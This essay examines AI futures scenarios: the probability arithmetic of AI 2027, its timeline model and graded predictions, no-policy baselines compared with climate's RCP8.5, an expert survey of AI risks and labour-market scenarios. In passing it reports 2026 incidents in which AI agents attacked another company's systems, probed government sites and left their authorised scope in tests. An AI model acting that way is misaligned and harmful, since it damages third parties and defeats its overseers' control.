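Writing a scenario in detail can show that a step is missing. Someone can say in one sentence that the world should slow down until alignment is solved. When the team tried to write those events month by month, it failed, and it learned how much that sentence leaves out. A detailed story can also turn out wrong in ways that a vague one can't, and it gives critics specific claims to dispute.

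The price is that every added detail makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given that the previous ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. For the whole story to be as likely as not, each step would have to be about 93% likely.

Correlation between the steps doesn't change this, because the 80% is already conditional on the earlier steps. But it is a reason to give some steps more than 80%. For example, Lifland argues that if AI automates coding soon, superintelligence will probably follow quickly, since both would mean that progress needs less computing power than people feared.

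Choosing the likeliest event at every step also makes a timeline unusually calm. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include a strange event, yet the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97^36, or about 67%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably should have had more strange events.

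### Why detailed stories seem likely

A scenario with an 11% chance of happening can still be useful, as long as readers don't think the chance is 60%. Psychologists have good evidence that people make this sort of mistake.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was bright, outspoken and concerned about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The second can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

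They also tested 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second, so adding an event made the forecast seem over three times as likely. The invasion gives a reason for the break, and a story is easier to believe when it includes causes, as a good scenario does.

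Imagining an outcome can have a similar effect. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, John Carroll (1978) asked people before the 1976 US election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, about 47% of homeowners who had imagined having cable television later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who had only received information about it.

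People also judge an outcome to be more likely when it is broken into cases. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so in this case the added detail made the estimates more accurate.

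None of these experiments used AI scenarios. They suggest that reading *AI 2027* will make its path seem more likely, but they don't show whether the reader's earlier estimate was more accurate. Someone who had never thought about how an AI could take power may well have started with too low an estimate. The team chose the format partly for this effect on readers. Lifland told Filan that a scenario feels more pressing and real than an abstract argument.

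The team responds to the arithmetic by saying that the story stands for a family of similar paths. Kokotajlo hoped that it would "rhyme with reality", and Lifland agreed with Filan that any real future will also contain plenty of unlikely details. This response seems right but incomplete. If six of the ten steps could have gone differently without changing the outcome, the relevant probability is that of the other four, 0.8^4, or about 41%.

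However, somebody has to say which four features define the family of paths, because a family with no agreed boundary is very hard to refute. The theft looks essential, since the committee has less reason to race if China never steals the model. It is less clear whether OpenBrain must have close American competitors. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores a variant in which two rivals are only one month behind.

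### The timeline model and its critics

Most of the technical criticism concerns the model that forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* describes two methods. The first extends a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a research organisation. The second, called benchmarks-and-gaps, estimates when AI will reach top scores on a set of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work.

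For the first method, a great deal depends on whether the doublings get faster. Suppose that the next doubling of task length takes four months and each one after it takes a fraction r of the time before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

4 / (1 − r) months.

With r = 0.9, AI can do tasks of any length after 40 months. With r = 0.99, it takes 400 months, or about 33 years, and with r = 1 it never happens. These figures are invented, and the real model measures progress in computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) instead of months, but it is sensitive to r in the same way.

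Past data can't settle the value of r. Lifland relied mainly on an intuition that AI needs fewer new skills to go from a 100-year task to a 500-year one than from a one-minute task to a five-minute one. He gave accelerating doublings a 45% chance in the original model and gives them about 90% in its successor. He concedes that the method's two biggest limitations are uncertainty about the shape of this curve and wide disagreement about how long a task AI must handle before it can replace human coders.

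Lifland says two critics, Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal, found real problems in the model, and the team changed it in response. A graph the team had shared also contained an error and showed faster progress than the model's central path. Lifland rejects titotal's broader view that this kind of forecasting has little value. The model's median forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own was 2030 because he had allowed for unknown mistakes in the model. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

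In *Comments on AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that the benchmarks-and-gaps method has a poor record, because people keep discovering new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. A respondent argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from what superhuman coding requires, but accepts the warning, since people once thought that an AI able to master chess would have general intelligence.

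The team replaced the model in December 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the new one put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before then.

### How the predictions have fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland (2026) compared the scenario's first chapters with what happened. He found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The newest grading, a 2026 update from AI Futures Project, puts the pace at roughly 70–90% of what was predicted.

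| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Chinese government starts merging the country's AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it |
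| China's best models behind the US | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| Leading company secure against top criminal hackers | Mid-2026 | Doubtful |

Lifland's headline figure of 65% is an average over categories of prediction. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those are about computing power, so his choice is reasonable. The later figure of 70–90% is not directly comparable with the 65%, because the 2026 update dropped some older predictions. These included the predictions of mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had proved inaccurate.

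Progress on task length was 1.04 times as fast as in a central path from the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the erroneous graph. The team's least accurate quantitative prediction was how much the public would care about AI, though the team thinks it may have chosen a poor survey to measure this.

The team is grading its own work, and some of the predictions are open to interpretation. One reader of Lifland's post pointed out that Lifland never names the leading company in it, even though the length of that company's lead is one of the predictions being graded. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to compare the predictions of influential models of AI with outcomes, as happens in climate modelling. *AI 2027* would be a good candidate.

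The team has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's AGI estimate had slipped to about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved up his median for an "automated coder", a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The newest update moves the team's dates slightly earlier again.

That update adds a simpler way to forecast the automated coder. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central guesses are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of spring 2028.

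The weak point is the estimate of today's uplift. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04x, the same calculation gives a timeline of about 44 months, ending in 2030.

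Two other methods, based on company revenue and on task length, give dates similar to those from the uplift method, and this agreement makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. It is only modest support, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before he set his uplift figures.

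The new forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The team had been unclear about this before. The change makes the forecasts harder to check, because if governments intervene and AGI comes late, nobody will know for certain whether the forecast was wrong.

So far, the grading covers only the part of the story that mostly extended existing trends. Lifland expects that even at the end of 2026, it will be hard to say with high confidence whether the leap to superintelligence will begin in 2027. The committee's vote and both endings come later still. Accurate predictions of revenue and coding ability are weak evidence of how a government would behave in a crisis.

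## The assumed future without new policy

AI Futures Project's latest forecasts assume that no government slows AI development. Estimating a policy's effect requires an assumption like this, because that effect is the difference between the future with the policy and the future without it. Nobody can observe both, so analysts always have to invent part of the no-action baseline, and their choice can determine whether the policy looks worthwhile.

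### Three baselines, one measure

"No new policy" can mean several things. A frozen-policy baseline keeps today's laws and programmes unchanged. An announced-policy baseline adds what governments have promised, such as a law that parliament has passed but that takes effect in two years. An expected-policy baseline also includes what governments and companies haven't promised but will probably do.

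Suppose criminals use cloned voices to trick people into sending money, and a government is considering making banks hold large payments to new recipients for 24 hours. The delays would cost the public £200 million a year. Officials expect the hold to reduce annual losses from this fraud to £300 million in 2030 whatever else happens, because the remaining losses come from payments too small for the rule to cover.

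If policy is frozen, losses in 2030 will be £1,000 million. But the government has already announced that phone companies must block calls from faked numbers, which would cut losses to £700 million. Banks will probably tighten their own checks too, since they have to refund victims, and that would cut losses further to £400 million.

| Baseline | Losses without the hold | Losses the hold prevents | Benefit minus cost |
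|---|---|---|---|
| Policy frozen | £1,000m | £700m | +£500m |
| Announced policies included | £700m | £400m | +£200m |
| Expected policies included | £400m | £100m | −£100m |

These figures are invented. The hold is the same in every row, yet a supporter and an opponent could both do the arithmetic correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

With the frozen-policy baseline, the hold's estimated effect includes fraud that phone companies and banks would have stopped anyway. The expected-policy baseline avoids this, but it relies on guesses that are much harder to check than a list of laws. It can also become circular. If officials include a payment hold in the baseline because they think it is inevitable, the hold's calculated effect drops to zero, and the analysis no longer supports introducing it.

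In the United States, the White House budget office's Circular A-4 (2003) tells agencies to compare a proposed regulation with a baseline, their best assessment of how the world would look without it. This is close to an expected-policy baseline, because agencies should consider how markets will change, what rules other parts of government will issue and how well firms will comply. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice matters, the circular suggests showing the results against each.

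The UK Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, defines business as usual as the continuation of current arrangements without the proposal. Officials have to include it as a benchmark even when it would be unacceptable. Current arrangements also cost money and have consequences, so business as usual is not the same as doing nothing.

### The climate scenario that became "business as usual"

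Climate researchers argued for years over a baseline called RCP8.5, in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) describes it as always having been meant as a worst case, at around the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy. According to the paper, many people nevertheless presented it as the most likely "business as usual" outcome, partly because the modellers who build emissions scenarios and the climate scientists who use them communicated badly.

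RCP8.5's place in the top tenth of published scenarios was also easy to misread as a 10% chance of happening. Modellers had not designed those scenarios to be equally likely, as *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out.

In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) urged their colleagues to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. They argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy.

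Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway that August in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that total historical emissions were within 1% of the pathway, and that the pathway was also the best match for emissions up to mid-century under current and stated policies. They considered its emissions in 2100 still highly plausible. After a rejoinder from Hausfather and Peters, they published *Reply to Hausfather and Peters*, calling RCP8.5 "neither problematic nor misleading" in the subtitle.

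The two sides were partly answering different questions. Emissions pathways look much alike in their early years, so a close match from 2005 to 2020 is weak evidence about coal use in 2090. An insurer who wants to know about floods in 2040 can reasonably use a pathway that fits until mid-century, but a government that wants to know what its climate policies will have achieved by 2100 can't. Hausfather and Peters had the better argument for the government's purpose.

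Their view has since largely prevailed. Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026) described the next generation of climate scenarios, which has no pathway as high as RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues report that the new paper calls the old high-end emissions implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. But the World Climate Research Programme warns in its *cmip7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new high-end scenario.

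How much progress the world seems to have made on warming depends heavily on the baseline. Measured from RCP8.5, expected warming in 2100 has fallen by about 1.7°C. Hausfather and colleagues prefer to measure from the average of the published baselines, about 3.5°C. The new medium scenario, which roughly follows current policies, reaches 2.8°C, so they credit policy and technology with a reduction of about 0.7°C. The rest of the 1.7°C, more than half, comes from the choice of baseline. They regard the true baseline as unknowable, so even 3.5°C is an estimate.

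The retirement of RCP8.5 also did political damage. In May 2026, President Trump claimed that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) call this false in *Factcheck*. The claim was easy to make after people had spent years presenting a worst case as the expected future. Writers of AI scenarios take the same risk if they let readers believe their most alarming future will happen by default.

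The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought that doing so would not be very substantive. Dropping it doesn't tell anyone which baseline to use, but the phrase does confuse people, now including those in AI policy. The Centre for Future Generations' press release *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* uses it to mean that the world stays much the same, while other writers use it to mean that policy stays the same, which could easily lead to a very different world.

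The word "impossible" is also too strong. The centre's evidence is that society changes a great deal in all of its scenarios, but the centre chose and wrote those scenarios itself.

### Leaving the UK government out

GO-Science says its five futures "do not account for any policy intervention from the UK government". The details suggest that the government keeps its existing policies but adds no new ones. In the Transformation Economy scenario, where AI displaces many office workers, regulation still stops employers from automating certain jobs, planning constraints still delay British data centres, and the state pays a growing welfare bill.

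GO-Science's scenarios assume no new UK policy, but other governments still respond to events. In Augmented Growth, the US government uses a range of policies to control what the leading AI companies do. In Take-Off, it has combined those companies into a public-private partnership that decides who can use the best systems, and China has nationalised its AI sector.

It's difficult to leave new policy out of a scenario consistently. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the Five Eyes nations share safety standards with the EU. The UK is one of the Five Eyes, so it has presumably helped to write those standards and agreed to follow them. Citizens also get better healthcare through public services transformed by AI, which in Britain would take many government decisions. A department testing whether the UK should join an international safety agreement couldn't use Augmented Growth as its no-action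 baseline, because the UK is already in one. It would need a variant in which the allies had agreed without Britain.

The rule also requires officials to imagine a passive government. In Transformation Economy, unemployment has reached recession levels, there are large protests, and AI is the decisive political issue. A real government would respond, perhaps badly. GO-Science accepts that a loss of public trust could bring significant intervention, but treats this as outside its scope. That is reasonable for scenarios meant for testing policies, but it makes them unrealistic as forecasts of Britain in 2030.

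One of GO-Science's key findings is that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". The claim about harm draws on research and expert opinion as well as the scenarios. But the scenarios do not show that government intervention would prevent these harms, because all five leave out new UK policy and there is no scenario with it to compare them with.

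Three of the five futures score 4 or 5 out of 5 for security without any new UK policy, so the absence of government does not always lead to harm in these scenarios. Take-Off scores lowest, although the American and Chinese governments are most involved there. People in that future dismiss warnings about the leading AI system because the two governments are racing each other. GO-Science says that middle powers, including the UK, have lost significant influence in Take-Off. British policy would therefore achieve least in the scenario with the worst harm, unless it took effect well before the arms race began.

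The finding is easier to defend if it means only that some plausible futures without new UK policy include serious harm. Departments still have to work out whether UK action alone would reduce that harm or whether several states would need to act.

### What 272 experts expected

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares a future without new measures to one with them and gives numerical estimates for both. The estimates come from a three-round Delphi study, run between September and November 2025, in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Experts rated only risks in their own areas of expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

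For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

They did this under two sets of assumptions:

- Business as usual: organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures specifically against AI risks.
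- Pragmatic mitigations: organisations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address those risks.

Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, but five still had more than a 10% chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Relative fall |
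|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The other two that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%.

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI with abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether harm comes from misuse, the AI's own goals or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead.

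The survey's estimates are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do. The threshold for a catastrophe is also fairly low, since a loss of $100 billion counts even if nobody dies. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse events, such as 800 million deaths.

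Nobody should combine the 18 risks either. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85,

or about 85%. The experts never gave such an estimate, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high chance from their figures, because the risks are probably correlated. Some of them also overlap. An AI that helped someone to make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two rows.

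An expert who is too pessimistic in one scenario is probably too pessimistic in the other, which may make the falls between the two scenarios more reliable than the levels. However, nobody knows what the experts imagined would cause the falls. The researchers kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short because a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, could have anchored the answers. They accept that "different experts may have imagined different policy packages".

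This matters most for competitive dynamics, which has the largest relative fall in the table. A company or country that slows down alone bears the whole disadvantage while everyone else shares the benefit, so it is surprising that merely pragmatic efforts would cut the risk from 16.6% to 7%. Some experts may have had an international agreement in mind, and others national laws or better testing by companies. The fall could therefore be cited both for a treaty and as evidence that a treaty is unnecessary.

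"Business as usual" was also ambiguous. When the experts answered, the EU had passed its AI Act but many of the Act's duties had yet to take effect, so experts could differ on whether to count them as existing practice or additional mitigation. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the bigger falls could partly reflect mitigations already under way. If so, an announced-policy baseline would already include some of the reduction credited to new measures.

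### Would nobody react?

The experts had to imagine five years in which no company or government added a new safeguard against AI risks, while the harms grew serious enough to kill a million people. Such inaction would be easy to believe for a few months, but it would need an explanation if it lasted five years, through one disaster after another.

The Centre for Future Generations' original list of scenario drivers included a leading company reaching a danger threshold at which its own safety policy requires a pause. The team was unsure whether the company would stop or find a way to continue.

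Events in 2026 provide some evidence. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that it then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again after more incidents, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety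 tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The companies announced these pauses as their own decisions, so the pauses are compatible with a baseline that assumes the law stays the same. They are harder to reconcile with a baseline that assumes companies add no new safeguards. The Delphi study's business-as-usual scenario was meant to run until 2030, but within a year of the survey it no longer matched the two companies' behaviour.

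Companies may not take care of the problem without government intervention. The August pause was short, and OpenAI had further incidents afterwards. Companies can also loosen their practices. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. A baseline that assumes company practices won't change can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The new climate scenarios allow for the second possibility by including a high-emissions pathway in which governments roll back existing policies. AI scenarios would benefit from an equivalent in which companies and governments abandon existing safeguards.

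"No action" is a coherent assumption when it applies to a named actor and a named policy. For example, "Parliament passes no new AI law before 2030" still allows everyone else to respond to events. Assuming that nobody does anything becomes less coherent with each disaster in the scenario. A writer who needs a baseline for a long and eventful future could specify how people will react, for example that companies stop training for a month after each serious incident and then resume. The writer would then credit a law requiring a three-month stop with only the two extra months.

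### Agreement as an assumption or a conclusion

States also react to events, so a writer has to decide whether to include international coordination in the baseline. The Centre for Future Generations made a binding agreement one of its nine yes/no inputs. It expected public backlash against AI to make an agreement more likely. It also thought that widespread belief that AI is conscious could affect the chances and details of an agreement, and that large-scale misuse could affect the chances of a treaty or an arms race.

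Because the team assumes the agreement from the start, it can explore what an agreement would lead to without first explaining how the US, the EU, China and at least 17 others came to sign it. The finished scenario is therefore not evidence that they would sign. Assuming an agreement doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. In both endings of the centre's Diplomacy scenario, a major AI incident slows the growth of training runs. AI research then continues on a steady, controlled path in one ending, but competition pushes developers back towards larger models in the other.

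Writers can instead conclude that states should coordinate, by describing a future in which states don't cooperate and showing it ending badly. *AI 2040: Plan A* and Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 each include a future of inaction that supports the course they recommend. Saeri and colleagues also conclude that some AI risks may require international coordination, because cyberattacks, disinformation and races between developers cross borders, while most legislation applies within one country. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't come from the experts' ratings. The researchers asked the experts how bad the risks were and who should deal with them, but not whether any particular measure would work.

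To make the case for an agreement, policy writers need to compare a bad future without it to the same future with it, including cheating and the agreement's drawbacks. GO-Science's scenarios allow a rough comparison. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have equally capable AI, but Augmented Growth scores 5 for cooperation and 5 for security, while Transformation Economy scores 1 and 4. Taken at face value, going from the least cooperation to the most adds one point of security. But the two futures also differ in who controls AI and how widely people use it, so cooperation might add more than one point, or nothing. Isolating its effect would require rewriting Augmented Growth without the shared standards and leaving everything else the same.

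## Scenarios about job loss and the policies they support

In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but unemployment stays stable in the first and reaches recession levels in the second. AI's capabilities alone are therefore not enough to predict how many people will lose their jobs.

If an AI system can prepare a company's accounts, an accountancy firm may still not use it because the firm would be liable for the AI's mistakes. If the firm does use it, it could take on twice as many clients with the same staff, or keep the same clients and dismiss half the staff. The dismissed accountants might find work checking what the AI produces, take a lower-paid job in a care home, or remain unemployed. The money saved could go to the clients, the firm's owners or the company that sells the AI, which may be in another country.

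A labour scenario has to make an assumption at each of these steps, and writers differ in which step they vary. In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, an article for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Korinek (2023) mainly varied what AI can do. In his first scenario, AI automates some mental work, but the people affected move into jobs that are more productive on average. In the other two, AI becomes able to do all human work, within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Korinek gave each of the three scenarios more than a 10% chance.

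In the economic model behind that article, which he built with Suh in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Automation takes tasks away from people, while investment in machines and buildings makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if human tasks have a maximum complexity and AI reaches it.

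A later IMF exercise used the same assumptions about what AI can do in both of its scenarios and varied how fast it spreads. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where economists and AI experts assumed that AI could do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s. In one scenario, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow adoption. In the other, firms automate quickly across the whole economy, many people lose their jobs, and a few large AI companies gain most of the economic power.

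### Similar AI, different labour markets

GO-Science's two scenarios differ at nearly every step after capability. In Augmented Growth, most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, and people still review the AI's work, deal with clients and set strategy. Real wages grow at a rate last seen in the 2000s, and the better-paid workers spend more, which supports jobs in restaurants and construction.

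In Transformation Economy, an AI replacement costs much less than an employee, and only half of the workers it replaces find new work, often for lower pay. Households then spend less, which cancels almost all of the economic growth that AI would otherwise have brought.

In Transformation Economy, AI doesn't become this capable until 2029, but by 2030 it has displaced a large share of office workers. Few retraining programmes could keep up with job losses that fast.

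The pair doesn't show whether the law, custom or the shortage of computing power does most to protect workers in Augmented Growth. A government can keep the law in place, but jobs that depend on the shortage may last only until companies build more data centres. GO-Science warns that the conditions keeping people involved may not hold in the long term.

### Job loss as an uncertainty or a consequence

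GO-Science now scores labour displacement separately from adoption, so it can describe a future like Augmented Growth, in which people use AI heavily but mostly keep their jobs.

But the new scale still combines two things that could vary independently. At 1, AI mainly assists workers and creates many new roles, while at 5 it mainly replaces them and creates fewer. A future in which AI destroys many jobs and also creates many has no obvious place on this scale. Take-Off, for example, scores 5 even though it describes many new roles, mostly in physical or face-to-face work. Pay and job quality don't affect the score either.

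The Centre for Future Generations defined job loss as AI raising US unemployment by at least five percentage points, then left it out of its nine core questions. It reasoned that job loss largely depends on how autonomous AI is, which the question about automated AI research partly covers. This kept the list short, but it treats futures with the same AI and very different labour markets as one future. AI that speeds up laboratory work may also be bad at office work such as payroll, so the centre's question about AI agents doing office tasks is a closer substitute for job loss.

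The team treated job loss only as a result of AI, but it can also affect whether governments sign an international agreement. The team thought a public backlash would make an agreement more likely, and mass unemployment is an obvious reason for such a backlash.

### Four futures for the workforce

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026), written mainly for businesses, uses a two-axis grid to set out scenarios for 2030. The axes are the speed of AI progress and whether workers have the skills to use AI.

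| | Workers have the skills | Workers lack the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast AI progress | Supercharged Progress: many occupations disappear, but new ones grow quickly | The Age of Displacement: firms automate faster than workers can retrain, and unemployment jumps |
| Gradual AI progress | Co-Pilot Economy: AI mostly assists workers | Stalled Progress: firms automate routine work to fill gaps, and few of them gain much |

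In Supercharged Progress, wages fall steeply in most sectors even though the workforce is ready. Readers could still easily conclude that training is the answer to job loss, because skills are one of the two axes and training moves the world into a better column however AI develops.

The World Economic Forum also makes a questionable assumption about why firms automate. In The Age of Displacement, firms automate partly because they can't find enough people with the right skills, so more training would reduce automation. In Transformation Economy, firms automate because AI is cheaper than people. Training someone to use AI does little to protect their job if the AI can do the whole job for less.

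### A model with numbers

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for most of the steps for the United States. They wrote it for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, though the views are their own. In their model, AI affects management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of workers, but does not affect physical work. They do not assign probabilities to their three scenarios.

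| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks for which firms use AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI's work that replaces people (r) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated (n) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Multiplying these gives the share of tasks that people lose, after counting the new ones they gain:

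m × d × r × (1 − n).

People lose 1% of work in the modest scenario, about 7% in the substantial one and 27% in the extreme one. The amount of work done with AI is 7.5 times larger in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, but the amount that people lose is 27 times larger. If AI were as capable and widespread as in the extreme scenario, but replaced people and created new tasks at the modest scenario's rates, people would lose only 7.5%. The difference between 7.5% and 27% illustrates the contrast between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy.

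Displaced workers then have to look for other jobs. In the modest scenario, changing occupation is as hard as it was in the 2010s. In the extreme one, an office worker's search outside office work is about a quarter as effective. This figure is an assumption, because AI has not yet displaced enough people for anyone to measure it.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
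| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among office and professional workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Their wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of national income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

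The substantial scenario would not count as job loss under the Centre for Future Generations' definition, because unemployment rises by only 0.8 percentage points. Most of the people who leave office work find other jobs.

Unemployment is high in both the extreme scenario and Transformation Economy, but the economy grows by 15% a year in the first and has hardly any extra growth in the second. The main reason is that Korinek and colleagues, as they acknowledge, leave out the effect of unemployed people spending less. GO-Science includes that effect, but the outcome varies by scenario. In Take-Off, luxury spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing despite even higher unemployment. It matters a great deal which is right, because a government can compensate people much more easily if the economy is a third larger.

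The writers also disagree about how displaced office workers would fare in other jobs. In the extreme scenario, physical work becomes scarce and valuable, and anyone who switches to it immediately earns the going wage. The model probably makes switching look too attractive, because it ignores lost experience and rapid advances in robotics. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy, displaced workers end up in care, hospitality and construction, earning significantly less than before. In The Age of Displacement, so many people move into such jobs that there isn't enough work for them all.

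### What the employment data show so far

The newest American evidence does not show AI causing a general rise in unemployment. Korinek and colleagues call AI's effects on the labour market so far "relatively muted". *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no widespread displacement, but it does find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers.

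These findings are compatible. If young people in highly exposed jobs make up 2% of all workers, a 19% shortfall among them would be about 0.4% of the workforce, and some of the missing workers would have jobs elsewhere, so the national unemployment rate would hardly move. A gap between groups doesn't by itself prove that AI is responsible, because employers may have cut junior hiring for other reasons.

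Young workers could struggle in nearly every scenario. In Slow Burn, the mildest of GO-Science's futures, AI mostly displaces people in junior roles. In Transformation Economy, entry-level recruitment collapses while demand for experienced experts holds up. Participants in the IMF exercise expected licences, unions and political protection to shield older workers if AI spread slowly. A gap between younger and older workers is therefore a reason to help young people now, but it is weak evidence about which future is coming.

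The calm in the overall figures doesn't show which scenario is right either. Korinek and colleagues start all three scenarios from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14% of tasks and firms used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the early part of the extreme scenario would look roughly like the United States today. Current figures therefore can't yet refute the extreme scenario, but they aren't evidence for it.

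Job losses among experienced workers in the same occupations would be a more useful sign, as would displaced people taking much longer to find new jobs. Wages might also give an early warning, but the evidence on starting pay in exposed occupations is mixed.

### Policies a country can adopt alone

Most of the policies in these scenarios are domestic, and each works only under certain conditions. Retraining, for example, requires new jobs that will last. Some participants in the IMF exercise doubted that retraining would be reliable when the occupations people train for are shrinking.

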